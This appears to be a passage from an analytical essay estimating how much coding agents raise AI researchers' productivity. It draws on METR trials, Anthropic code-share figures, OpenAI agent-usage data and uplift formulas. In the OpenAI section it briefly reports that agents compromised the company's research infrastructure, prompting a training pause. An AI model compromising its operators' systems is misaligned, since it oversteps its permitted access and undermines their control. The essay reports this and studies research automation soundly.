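People also misjudge how long their work takes even when they have just finished it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial in which METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on real programming tasks. Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI but, as Kwa recounts, believed it had made them about 20% faster. They were misjudging the effect of a tool, which is harder to judge than the length of a meeting. The result is one reason METR (2026), in its review of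 a risk report from Anthropic, gave little weight to a staff survey the company had cited. METR also objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing.

Owen's sample of eight participants was not random and is too small to support strong conclusions about AI researchers as a whole. Five of the eight expected large savings from an experiment-running agent. Even if the sample had been random, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all researchers who agree would run from about 24% to 91%.

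Differences between roles make the problem worse. Suppose six researchers on a team of ten spend 65% of their time on engineering, two senior researchers spend 30% and two managers spend 5%. The team's average is 46%, but an interviewer who met only those six researchers would hear 65%. The scale of the experiments matters too. Owen's participants who ran small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate task, whereas the two who described it in detail found it a significant part of their work. The narrow and broad readings therefore give almost the same answer for researchers who run small experiments, but could give very different answers for researchers like those two.

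### What a proper measurement would record

Chan and colleagues propose software that monitors a researcher's screen and uses AI to sort the work into activities. The company would then report the mean and median share of time that all its researchers spend on each activity, and track how those shares change. The table shows how the activities on the proposal's list would fit the two readings of software engineering.

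| Activity | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and debugging code | Yes | Yes |
| Setting up infrastructure and tools | Partly | Yes |
| Running and monitoring experiments | No | Yes |
| Architecture and system design | Unclear | Unclear |
| Designing experiments and forming hypotheses | No | No |
| Analyzing results | No | No |
| Reading papers | No | No |
| Meetings and collaboration | No | No |
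| Directing AI assistants, reviewing their output and debugging their behavior | Depends on the task | Depends on the task |

The list would need some changes before anyone could use it to measure the share of time spent coding. "Architecture" could mean the design of a model, which is research, or the design of a program, which is engineering. The list has no category for creating datasets, although one of Owen's participants pointed out that this takes significant research effort. The software would also have to record what an AI assistant was working on, because checking its code is engineering but checking its summary of a paper isn't.

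A researcher often can't tell whether she is debugging or doing analysis until she finds the cause, so the log would have to record each investigation separately and let her label it afterwards.

Some work never appears on a screen. Chan and colleagues mention time spent thinking about a problem outside the office, and the mental effort of reviewing AI output, which may be high for the time it takes. One remedy is to ask people at random moments during the day what they are doing, so they don't have to remember it later. The sample should include managers and senior researchers, and cover different stages of a project, since the weeks around a large training run are probably unusual.

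A survey wouldn't need to be very large to estimate the average share of time researchers spend coding. If that share varies between people with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average from a random sample of eight has a margin of error of about 17 points. With 100 people, the margin falls to about 4. A single large company could run a survey of that size in a month.

Direct observation is feasible, since METR labeled screen recordings from 74 programming tasks by hand in its trial. Owen suggested recording AI researchers' screens in 2024, and METR (2026) plans time-use research. The main obstacles are privacy and commercial secrecy, because a detailed breakdown of researchers' time could reveal a company's priorities. Pistillo and colleagues complain that companies publish information about automation voluntarily, sporadically and using their own metrics. Time records would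 probably have the same problems without a common standard.

The remaining difficulty is that new logs can't be used to measure how researchers divided their time before AI tools. When the developers in METR's study could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time coding and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the AI's output.

A trial that forbids AI on randomly selected tasks would come closer to the baseline, since people would have to do those tasks roughly as they did before AI. But METR has found such trials increasingly expensive as people give up more by working without AI. A cheaper approach is to use transcripts of coding-agent sessions. METR (2026) took 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff, had a language model estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and compared this with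 the time people actually spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 times to 13 times. In principle, the same estimates could help reconstruct how many hours of engineering the work would once have required, though nobody would have bothered with some of those tasks before AI.

### A range for each reading

Any range is partly a matter of judgment until someone publishes better data. It makes most sense to estimate the average share of all working hours that went to engineering before coding agents, across the researchers and engineers who develop models at a frontier company.

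If engineering is defined narrowly, an estimate of 25% to 55% of researchers' time seems defensible. Informed people tend to guess half. The true figure could be much lower, because people probably overstate engineering when they rely on memory, and because detailed surveys of professional developers find that they spend surprisingly little of the week writing code. It's unlikely to be much higher, since the participant who gave the 60% figure counted running experiments and had a job unusually likely to produce a high figure.

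If engineering includes running experiments, preparing data and keeping clusters working, a reasonable range is 45% to 75% of researchers' time. These tasks must add something to the share under the narrow definition, and they may add a lot at companies that train very large models. The 60% answer and the 65% from the multiple-choice project both fall within this range, although neither comes from a representative sample. Managers and senior researchers lower the average.

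One half is therefore a sensible estimate for calculations that require a single number, as long as they are also run with higher and lower values. Individual researchers can fall well outside both ranges. But an average of 90% would leave four hours of a 40-hour week for all meetings, papers, plans and charts, which is very hard to reconcile with the work Owen's participants described.

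## What company records of AI-written code and agent use show

The estimate of one half applies to the years before coding agents. Agents have since taken over a good part of that work, and AI companies have begun to publish records of how much the agents do. Anthropic released figures about its code in June 2026, and OpenAI did the same for its agents in September. Most of these figures come from software logs, so they don't depend on anyone's memory. But the logs count lines of code, tokens, dollars and experiments, none of which converts easily into hours. Both companies also sell coding agents, which gives them a reason to publish impressive numbers.

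### Lines of code at Anthropic

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase by May 2026. Before Anthropic released an early version of Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

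The 80% figure is probably too low. Anthropic can't trace every line that Claude writes, and other software generated some of the lines it doesn't credit to Claude. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the eightfold increase in merged code. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and merges 800 now. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of those, 160 lines a day would come from somewhere else, so the engineer might be writing more by hand than before Claude Code existed. That's hard to believe at a company where one employee reported writing no code for about five months. If Claude's share were 95%, the remainder would be 40 lines a day.

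Anthropic's leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more, but they were including scripts and experimental code, which the 80% leaves out. That omission matters for AI research because a researcher who tests a gate and finds that it makes the model worse has no reason to merge her code. The shared codebase also includes the software behind products such as claude.ai. Both of the main figures therefore describe engineering across the whole company, and they may not describe the code behind experiments well.

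Code per person was flat from 2021 to 2024. It rose in 2025, when Claude began running code instead of suggesting snippets for people to paste, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked for longer on their own. Kwa puts it at 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic gives the baseline as 2024 in one passage and as 2021 to 2025 in another. These can't both be exactly right, because output was already rising in 2025, but the difference is small compared with a factor of eight.

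The average also depends on who counts as a contributor. In its chart, Anthropic divides by everyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months. The average would fall if sales staff started merging the occasional script and rise if occasional contributors stopped contributing. Kwa doubts that a shrinking pool of contributors explains much of the increase.

### Longer code and unnecessary code

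Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. AI may use more lines to do the same thing. Kwa looked for evidence of this in METR's 2025 trial with open-source developers. Ten of them finished some tasks with AI and some without, and their changes were an estimated 1.83 times as long when they could use it (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing eight by 1.83 to adjust for the extra length leaves about 4.4 times as much code.

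This correction is shaky because it rests on ten people and on models that are now well out of date. Kwa doubts that verbosity inflates the total by more than a factor of about two. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the baseline, and newer models don't seem much more verbose than older ones, so verbosity can't explain most of the later rise to eight times the baseline. However, people who produce code very quickly have less time to read it, and code that nobody reads can get longer without anyone objecting.

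The other problem is code that does something new but not very useful. Kwa reports that METR's staff generate a lot of it, including a tool that diagrams how all the tasks in a project depend on one another and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one check. Nobody would have written these by hand, but they add to the line count just as code that answers a research question does.

In a larger example from Anthropic, Claude shipped over 800 fixes in April 2026 that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes improved the service, but Anthropic presents them as work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so the four years shouldn't be counted as time saved.

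More code also needs more review. Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, so Claude now reads proposed changes before staff merge them. The company checked old changes and found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Many staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is about as good now, though they don't all agree. Review counts as engineering under either definition of the term, so a company could in principle merge eight times as much code while its engineers spend as many hours on engineering as before.

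The records of completed work are in some ways more informative than the line counts. Claude Code's success rate on the most open-ended tasks that staff give it reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one of these tasks, a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, and finished in about two hours what would normally take two to three days. Cases like this are close to the work that Owen's interviewees found so slow. However, another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and the mix of tasks changes from month to month, which makes the 76% figure less reliable.

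Anthropic also gives each new model the same test, which avoids the problem of a changing mix. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 sped up the code about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview sped it up about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times. In 2024, Owen's interviewees weren't sure that AI could automate this kind of performance engineering. The 52-times figure depends on how slow the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training runs.

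### Feeling faster and being faster

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. That last condition is useful because it is meant to exclude diagrams and dashboards that people would not otherwise have made. The question covered all output, not just code, so the answer is an estimate of researcher uplift and can't be compared directly with the growth in code.

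The figure is only an opinion, and Anthropic expects the true one to be somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the wording or their own biases, and partly because of METR's research on how developers judge their own productivity.

The central study in that research is METR's early 2025 trial, which covered 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. With AI, the developers thought they were working at 1.2 times their normal speed but were actually working at 0.84 times, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4. If Anthropic's researchers overestimated by the same factor, their fourfold gain would really be about 2.8-fold.

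There is no particular reason to think the error would be the same size. The developers in the trial had older models and, as Kwa points out, the mismatch came partly from inexperience with AI, which is hardly a problem at Anthropic. But the developers had just done similar tasks without AI and could compare, whereas a researcher who hasn't worked without an agent for a year has to imagine working without one. Kwa also thinks coding has become more fun, which could make people spend more time on it than the research needs, and perhaps feel more productive than they are.

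The trial is therefore a good reason to discount the poll, but it can't show that agents slow researchers down in 2026, because it tested a different generation of tools on a different kind of work.

METR was more careful in its 2026 survey of technical workers, asking separately how much AI increased people's speed and how much it increased the value of what they produced. These can differ a lot, since someone who builds a barely useful dashboard ten times as fast as they could by hand has gained very little. For one of the value questions, METR also asked for estimates for March 2025 and March 2027. Elsewhere it asked what people spend on AI tools and what payment they would accept to give them up. Kwa summarizes the self-reported gain as around 2x, averaged over a wide range of engineers and researchers, which is half of Anthropic's median. The gap could reflect differences in the workers,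 the models they had access to, or the wording of the questions.

METR found that it couldn't properly rerun the trial to settle this. According to Kwa, AI had become useful enough that developers' preference for using it ruled out a randomized trial. Such a trial needs people who will do half of their tasks without AI. If those who gain most from AI refuse to take part, or withhold the tasks they would hate to do by hand, the trial will underestimate how much AI helps. Their reluctance is evidence that developers get something valuable from the tools, but it doesn't show how much.

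### Agents at work in OpenAI's research teams

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, so this average is about 25 hours, equivalent to every member of the organization running one agent around the clock. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. OpenAI calls everyone in the organization a researcher, including people who build infrastructure, manage projects or otherwise support the research.

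Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of research output for every day that the human researchers work. But the figure measures running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a fix that doesn't work adds as much as one that spends eight hours on a fix that does. The figure could also understate output, because some agents finish in two hours what takes a person several days.

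The median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent time per day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $600 a day would come to $150,000. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, the company's chart shows daily spending per researcher close to zero in February and about $150 in June. It stayed there into July, then rose steeply to roughly $600 by late August. Willison's best guess is that staff had gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

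It's very unlikely that research became four times as fast in those few weeks. OpenAI was restricting some of its research at the time. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. It paused this training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. Spending on agents rose while researchers were losing access to some of their usual experiments, and part of the extra work may have gone into adapting those experiments to the new restrictions.

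Token counts have grown even faster than spending. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that median AI use in the Research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, compared with 27 times in Engineering and 13 times in Legal. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, gives a similar figure for researchers and introduces it as rapid growth in output, meaning text generated by a model. Such growth does not by itself show that people complete more work in the same proportion, such as 13 times as much legal work in Legal.

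The number of experiments is a closer measure of research. OpenAI found that experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025. The company notes that Codex use rose too, but also that it had far more computing power than in 2025. More computing power would let people run more experiments even if they coded no faster. The count also doesn't measure the quality or size of the experiments.

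OpenAI's evidence about technical support is probably the most useful for estimating how much engineering time agents save. Researchers who can't get an experiment to run often ask other teams for help in an internal channel, and the number of posts there fell during 2026. As far as the company knows, the questions didn't move to another channel run by people. Several teams that held office hours for these questions noticed fewer people coming, and one stopped holding them. (According to Kahn, several teams stopped.) Each question that an agent answers saves time for both the person who would have asked it and the colleague who would have replied. The number of posts is also harder to distort than a count of lines of code, because nobody posts to raise a productivity figure. An Anthropic employee described the same change with some regret, because small favors such as getting a colleague's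 script to run had helped people get to know each other.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at tasks that researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person and left out those with unclear outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention. An intervention may take five minutes or an afternoon, so the agents could have saved anywhere from very little to nearly all of the time those tasks would take a person.

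The company published further measurements in November. According to Udinmwen, they showed that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, and that agent costs for the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. The 46% isn't directly comparable with the September figure, which covers longer tasks and only the successful ones. Both figures suggest that researchers still have to monitor work that would take a person half a day.

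OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such tasks are mostly experiment implementation. A system can meet that definition and still need frequent help, and it doesn't have to choose any experiments itself. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Kahn describes as a system that could set its own research questions with less human supervision.

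### What the agents' tokens went on

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output tokens by type of work, using Epoch AI's published list of research tasks. In January 2026, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a very small share.

Monitoring runs counts as software engineering only under the broad definition, as does much of the technical help researchers need, such as getting a job to start on the cluster. So during 2026 the agents spread from narrowly defined software engineering into work that only the broad definition covers.

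The small fraction for planning is harder to interpret because plans are short. If an agent proposes an experiment in 200 tokens and then writes 20,000 tokens of code to run it, planning makes up about 1% of its output, even if the agent chose every experiment itself. The small fraction could also mean that agents contribute almost nothing to decisions about what to research, and OpenAI says that people still set its priorities. Anthropic has tested its models' judgment more directly by asking them to pick the next step in real research sessions.

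Counts of output tokens also understate monitoring work. An agent that watches a training run overnight reads many log entries but writes very little unless something breaks, even though it might save a person eight hours.

The totals also depend heavily on a few people. OpenAI reported in June that Codex produced 99.8% of the tokens its staff generated each week, while the average worker's share was a little over 85%. The overall share is higher because the heaviest users generate so many tokens. At the 99th percentile, one person's agents ran for a combined total of more than 60 hours a day. A breakdown of all research tokens may therefore mostly describe the heaviest users' work, while a breakdown of working hours would give each person's week roughly equal weight.

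### From lines and tokens to hours

Suppose a researcher used to spend 20 hours a week coding, and an agent now writes 95% of her lines. She might spend five hours a week instructing it and checking its work, or she might still spend 20 because she has started more projects. Her share of the lines is 5% in both cases, so we can't work out her hours from it.

*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) covers a later figure that readers could easily misinterpret in the same way, since people may spend much more than 74% of their time on the tasks Claude doesn't lead.

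The share of work that people do can also shrink just because agents do more. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic calls setting directions a single-digit fraction of the work, and imagines staff spending most of their time on it while Claude does the rest. The figure is part of an argument about the future rather than a measurement, and the total includes everything the agents do, so it doesn't show that engineering was over 90% of the job. If agents do nine times as much work as people, the people's share is 10% even if they spend all their time choosing experiments.

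When AI makes coding faster, researchers may spend either less or more time on it. A researcher might code less because she is now short of good ideas or of time to interpret results. OpenAI expects something like this, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up a growing share of researchers' effort. But faster coding also makes more things worth coding. If a tool that used to take a week now takes an hour, she may build ten that she would once have skipped, and spend more time coding than before.

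Code output alone can't distinguish these cases. Kwa uses a simple relation:

M = g × (coding time now ÷ coding time before)

Here M is code output and g is the coding speed-up, the increase in code per hour of coding. The table uses Kwa's results for a researcher who used to spend half her time coding and now produces eight times as much code.

| Share of time now spent coding | Implied coding speed-up (g) |
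|---|---|
| 17% | 23 |
| 32% | 12.5 |
| 50% | 8 |
| 70% | 5.7 |
| 83% | 4.8 |

The same eightfold increase could come from a researcher who has nearly stopped coding or from one who does little else. Kwa considers a coding share much below 17% implausible because it would require an enormous speed-up on every hour of coding. If part of the increase is verbosity, all the speed-ups in the table fall in proportion. For example, a verbosity factor of 1.83 reduces the 8 in the middle row to 4.4.

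OpenAI's November measurements cover both how researchers spend their time and how many lines of code they change, which are the right two things to track together. Calculating the speed-up from them would also require data on how the same people spent their time before they had agents.

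## From a share of hours to a gain in researcher output

A researcher who used to code for half her week and now produces eight times as much code isn't doing eight times as much research. Her gain in research output depends on how much of her work was coding, how useful the extra code is, and what she does with any hours she saves. Economists have standard formulas that calculate researcher uplift (U) from the coding share (s) and either the coding speed-up (g) or code output (M). Uplift is how many times as much research work a person gets done with AI as without it, with computing power held fixed.

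### If the list of tasks stays the same

Suppose the researcher has a fixed list of things to do, and call the time it used to take 1. Coding took s of that time and everything else took 1 − s. If she now codes g times as fast, the coding takes s/g and the rest takes as long as before. The whole list takes (1 − s) + s/g, so in the time she once needed for one list she can finish this many:

U = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/g)

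This is Amdahl's law. According to *Amdahl's law and agentic coding*, it dates from 1967 and is named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who was thinking about how much faster a computer runs when one part of it improves. The law gives the factor of about 1.8 for the cook with the chopping machine.

With a coding share of one half and a coding speed-up of 8, U is 1 / (0.5 + 0.0625), or 1.78. A speed-up of 100 raises U only to 1.98, and it can never exceed 2, because the other half of the work takes as long as before. In general, the ceiling is 1 / (1 − s), which is 1.4 for someone who codes 30% of the time and 3.3 for someone who codes 70%. Under this formula, once coding is eight times as fast, further improvements in coding agents add little to U, which depends mostly on the coding share.

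### If she changes what she does

When coding takes less time, people change what they work on and do more tasks that need code, because they benefit from doing them. In a note on how people reallocate their time, METR (2026) therefore treats the Amdahl's law estimate, which it calls uplift on old tasks, as a lower bound.

METR's example is an engineer who writes documents and pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. Before AI, a document takes one hour and a pull request takes five. With AI, each takes an hour. An engineer who had split their time equally between the two could now finish the old workload 1.67 times as fast, but would do better to write more pull requests than before. If the value of the work is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises to 2.24 times its old level. Without AI, this new workload would have taken three times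 as long. That figure overstates the gain, because nobody would have chosen that mix of work without AI.

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove in *Formal Uplift* that the gain in value lies between the other two figures if people divide their time to get the most value from it and if doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. METR warns that people act on how much they believe AI helps them, and that large enough mistakes in that belief could reverse the order.

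To find where the true gain lies between the bounds, we need to know how well extra code makes up for a shortage of other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution (σ). Let C be the amount of code the researcher produces and R the amount of everything else she does, each as a multiple of its level before AI. If coding becomes g times as fast, the best she can do is to raise the ratio of code to other work by a factor of g^σ:

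C / R = g^σ

Her week hasn't become any longer, so the time for the code and the time for the rest must still add up to 1:

s × C/g + (1 − s) × R = 1

These two equations determine C and R. The usual way to combine them into a single quantity of research, Y, is the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [s × C^ρ + (1 − s) × R^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y was 1 before AI, so its new value is the uplift. Substituting for C and R gives:

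U = [s × g^(σ−1) + (1 − s)]^(1/(σ−1))

At σ = 0 both exponents are −1 and the formula turns back into Amdahl's law. At σ = 1 the last exponent would require dividing by zero, but as σ gets close to 1 the result gets close to something much simpler:

U = g^s

This is the Cobb-Douglas formula, the most common production function in economics. It has no ceiling. With s = 0.5 and g = 8, it gives the square root of 8, about 2.83.

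The table shows what σ means for a researcher who works 40 hours a week, used to code for 20 of them, and now codes eight times as fast.

| σ | Hours now spent coding | Code output (M) | Researcher uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4 | 1.8 | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 20 | 8 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 35.6 | 14.2 | 4.50 |

If σ is 0, every experiment needs fixed amounts of code and thought, so extra code is useless. She codes for four and a half hours and spends the rest of the week thinking of experiments and reading results. If σ is 1, she codes for as many hours as before and writes eight times as much. The extra code helps, but each additional piece helps less than the one before. If σ is 2, code is a good substitute for thought, and she spends nearly all her time coding. For example, instead of working out which of 30 settings is likely to be best, she has an agent write a program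 that tries them all.

Real research surely contains some of each. A sweep over 30 settings can replace an afternoon of theory, but she can't determine whether the gate is worth pursuing just by writing more code. U ranges from 1.78 to 4.5 in the table, so knowing the coding speed-up alone isn't enough to estimate U well.

### What eight times the code implies

In the July 2026 METR note, Kwa starts instead from code output, using the eightfold rise in merged code per person that Anthropic reported. Kwa sets the coding share at one half and assumes that AI helps only with coding and, for the moment, that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. For each value of σ, Kwa then calculates the coding speed-up that would have led people to produce eight times as much code, and the resulting uplift.

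| σ | Share of time now spent coding | Implied coding speed-up (g) | Researcher uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.5% | about 114 | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 23.3 | 2.75 |
| 0.7 | 32% | 12.5 | 2.80 |
| 1 | 50% | 8 | 2.83 |
| 1.5 | 70% | 5.7 | 2.86 |
| 2 | 83% | 4.8 | 2.91 |
| 3 | 95% | 4.2 | 3.07 |

Between σ = 0.5 and σ = 2, the uplift stays within about 3% of 2.83, although the implied speed-up varies by a factor of nearly five.

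How well code substitutes for other work affects the gain in researcher output in two ways that cancel out. When code is a poor substitute, people spend less time coding as it gets faster. They would produce eight times as much code only if each hour of coding had become enormously more productive, which would also free a lot of time for other work. When code is a good substitute, people spend more time coding as it gets faster, so part of the eightfold increase comes from more hours spent coding and the speed-up per hour must be modest. The extra code is then more valuable, but the productivity gain is smaller.

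The cancellation is so close only because of the particular number 8. For σ near 1, Kwa finds that:

change in ln U ≈ s × (1 − s) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The expression in square brackets is zero when ln M = 2, or M = e² ≈ 7.4. At M = 8 it is only 0.08. This is a coincidence, and the expression will move away from zero if code output keeps growing. If people produced 50 times as much code, the same equations would give an uplift of 3.7 at σ = 0.5 and 13.5 at σ = 2.

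An eightfold rise in code also constrains σ. If σ were 0, code and other work would grow in proportion, so a researcher who used to code half the time could use at most twice as much code. Kwa concludes that σ cannot be 0 and is probably at least 0.5, since a lower value would push the share of time spent coding below 17%.

That inference assumes that people use their time well. Someone convinced that code can't replace thought could instead accept that σ is low and conclude that much of the new code contributes nothing to research. We can't tell from the figure of eight which conclusion is right. Kwa points out that records of how people at Anthropic divide their time would help. If they still code for about as many hours as before, σ is close to 1, again assuming that they use their time well.

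### The coding share matters more than the elasticity

Kwa kept the coding share at one half, but the answer depends far more on that share than on σ. The entries below assume eight times as much code.

| Coding share (s) | U at σ = 0.5 | U at σ = 1 | U at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

The factor of eight measures code, so it applies to the narrow definition of software engineering, for which 25% to 55% of working time seemed defensible. Under Cobb-Douglas, that range gives an uplift between 1.7 and 3.1. The 70% row would apply if software engineering also included launching jobs and watching runs, but there is no evidence that researchers now do eight times as much of that work.

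A similar mismatch can arise in the speed-up. METR discusses an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory (2025) that the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They found that people regularly used Claude for tasks that make up 11% of work, weighted by wages, and estimated that it cut the time for those tasks by 80%, a fivefold speed-up. The Cobb-Douglas formula then gives 5^0.11, or about 1.19, which is close to their result. METR objects that the fivefold speed-up comes from the particular jobs people chose to give Claude. A translator might translate a paragraph five times as fast but get little help with the rest of the work. Similarly, if a researcher gives her coding agent the jobs it's good at, its speed on those jobs is weak evidence of how much it would speed up the others.

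### Is the new code worth as much as the old?

All of these results assume that eight times as many lines of code means eight times as much code in every way that matters. Kwa doesn't believe this, and uses much of the note to examine how much lower the results would be if the assumption is wrong.

Wordiness is the most straightforward problem. Dividing the eightfold increase by the factor of 1.83 from METR's 2025 trial lowers the Cobb-Douglas uplift to 2.1. The uplift still depends little on σ, falling from 2.2 at σ = 0.5 to 2.0 at σ = 2.

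Agents also probably help less with the code that matters most. A script that draws a chart can be sloppy, because the researcher will see at once if the chart looks wrong. Mistakes in the software that splits a model across hundreds of GPUs can be harder to notice, as Hugging Face found with its random seeds. Kwa splits code into low-stakes and high-stakes kinds, assumes that they are hard to substitute for each other (an elasticity of 0.5), and sets the speed-up on high-stakes code at the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code. If the two kinds used to take equal time, eight times as many lines means that people write low-stakes code 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast, which gives an uplift of 2.49.

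Kwa considers it plausible that low-stakes code took 30% to 90% of coding time, which gives an uplift of 2.33 to 2.66. A share above 90% would be hard to believe, given how much frontier research involves large experiments and reviewing code, and a share below 30% would require a speed-up of more than 45 times on the low-stakes part. This version is more sensitive than the simple one to the elasticity between the two kinds of code. At the ends of the range, changing the elasticity moves the uplift by 11% to 17% in either direction. Including the correction for wordiness lowers the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08.

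Some code written with AI works but wasn't much needed. METR's staff call a task a "Cadillac task" if a person takes it on only because AI has made it take so little effort. Cunningham and Whitfill report that one of them started building personal apps with Claude Code once it could produce a working app at the first attempt. Each app would previously have taken him months and now takes minutes. But he had made none before, even with earlier AI tools, which is decent evidence that he didn't value them highly. For tasks like this, comparing the time with AI to the time without it can overstate the productivity gain by an arbitrarily large factor.

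The formulas partly account for this, because each extra piece of code adds less than the last, especially when σ is low. Kwa also gives a lower limit on the code's value. Suppose a researcher spends an hour getting an agent to build a dashboard that would have taken 25 hours to write by hand. If she could have spent that hour writing important code by hand instead, the dashboard must be worth at least as much to her as one hour of important code, or 4% of what 25 hours of work would suggest. This limit is fairly weak, and it assumes that she chose well.

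She may not have divided her time in the best way. People may code more than their research needs because they enjoy it, and METR's trial showed that they can misjudge how much AI helps them. Suppose the best division of the week is still half and half, but she now spends 70% of it coding. If she produces eight times as much code in 1.4 times the hours, her coding speed-up is 5.7, and she does only 60% as much of everything else. Under Cobb-Douglas her uplift is √(8 × 0.6), or 2.2, compared with an estimate of 2.8 based on the code alone. She would get 2.4 if she went back to her old hours. Kwa expects this kind of error to grow as the tools improve, whereas the error from wordiness should stay closer to a constant factor.

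The estimate could also be too low, because it gives agents no credit for help with reading papers, planning or analysis. If agents make that work 1.3 times as fast, the Cobb-Douglas figure rises from 2.83 to 3.22. Overall, Kwa thinks the uplift at Anthropic from coding agents alone is probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate.

The note states that this is Kwa's opinion and that others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, found an uplift of 2 for a single researcher plausible but thought Kwa had inferred too much from one metric. Rush guessed that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it nearly worthless, which would leave roughly 2.5 times as much real code. That gives an uplift of about 1.6 under Cobb-Douglas. Rush also questioned whether it was clear which people the figures describe. This is a fair point, because the coding share of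 one half is a guess about researchers, while the eightfold increase covers the whole company. If the increase is concentrated among the product engineers, research has gained less.

Because the coding share is uncertain, the case for an uplift above 2 is weaker than the note suggests. With a share of 30% and the correction for wordiness, the uplift is 1.6, even without assuming that people are wasting their time. Coding agents still seem likely to have made researchers at Anthropic substantially more productive, since even the pessimistic combinations give an uplift well above 1. But a range narrower than 1.5 to 3 would overstate the precision of the estimate.

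### The dispute over Amdahl's law

The argument over whether Amdahl's law applies to AI research started well before the 2026 figures. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 2025 forecast predicted that AI systems would eventually speed up AI research by factors of hundreds or more. The essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objected that such speed-ups require nearly every activity to get faster. The law often starts to limit gains when people try to make a complicated system just twice as fast. AI research includes many activities, such as collecting data and designing evaluations, some of which will be harder to automate than others.

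Kokotajlo and Lifland anticipated the objection by imagining an AI that is brilliant at choosing experiments but no help in carrying them out. They argued that even if carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time, progress could more than double, because researchers would learn so much more from each experiment. This is correct as far as it goes. Amdahl's law measures how much faster people get through a given list of tasks and doesn't account for the gain from choosing a better list.

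The essay's answer was that progress isn't simply the quality of the experiments multiplied by the speed of running them. Research involves so many different activities that an excellent choice of experiment can't compensate for every activity that stays slow. Choosing good experiments is also an advanced skill, which AI will probably acquire well after it has learned to code. This second point is the stronger one for the argument from coding. An AI with superb research judgment could break through the ceiling, but the extra gain would come from its judgment, and the ceiling on what coding alone can achieve would remain.

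A better reply does concern coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that AI makes coding about 100 times as fast, and they agree that research as a whole would speed up far less, because people would still have to discuss results, decide what to try next and wait for experiments to run. But they also expect researchers to do things that used to be too much trouble. Agents could look for bugs before every experiment, even small ones. They could also watch each run and stop it once the answer is clear, whereas today even medium-sized experiments often run overnight with nobody watching. Researchers could test more variables at once or rule out more alternative explanations for a result.

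The researcher with the gated model lost two days to a wrong starting value that thorough tests might have caught before she launched anything. She hadn't written those tests because, for one idea among many, they would have taken more time than they were likely to save. With an agent, they take a few minutes. An estimate based on Amdahl's law leaves out this benefit because it counts only the time saved on work she was already doing.

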